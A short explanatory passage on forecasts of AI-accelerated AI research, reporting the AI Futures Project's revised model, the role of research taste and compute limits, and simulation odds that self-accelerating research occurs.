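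Estimates of the acceleration are uncertain, and Lifland has lowered his. He told AXRP that the original model assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress. But the faster researchers work, the sooner they run out of easy improvements. Faster coding also leaves them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

The AI Futures Project therefore pays most attention to research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of the same chips. The team modelled research done entirely by AI, with taste as the only thing still improving. With median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time instead. In this model, self-accelerating research is therefore a serious possibility but not the expected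 outcome. More chips would help in either case.

AI assistance would probably help least where experiments are slow. Testing a method meant to let a model learn a job over six months takes six months, unless researchers can build a realistic simulation of the job that runs faster.
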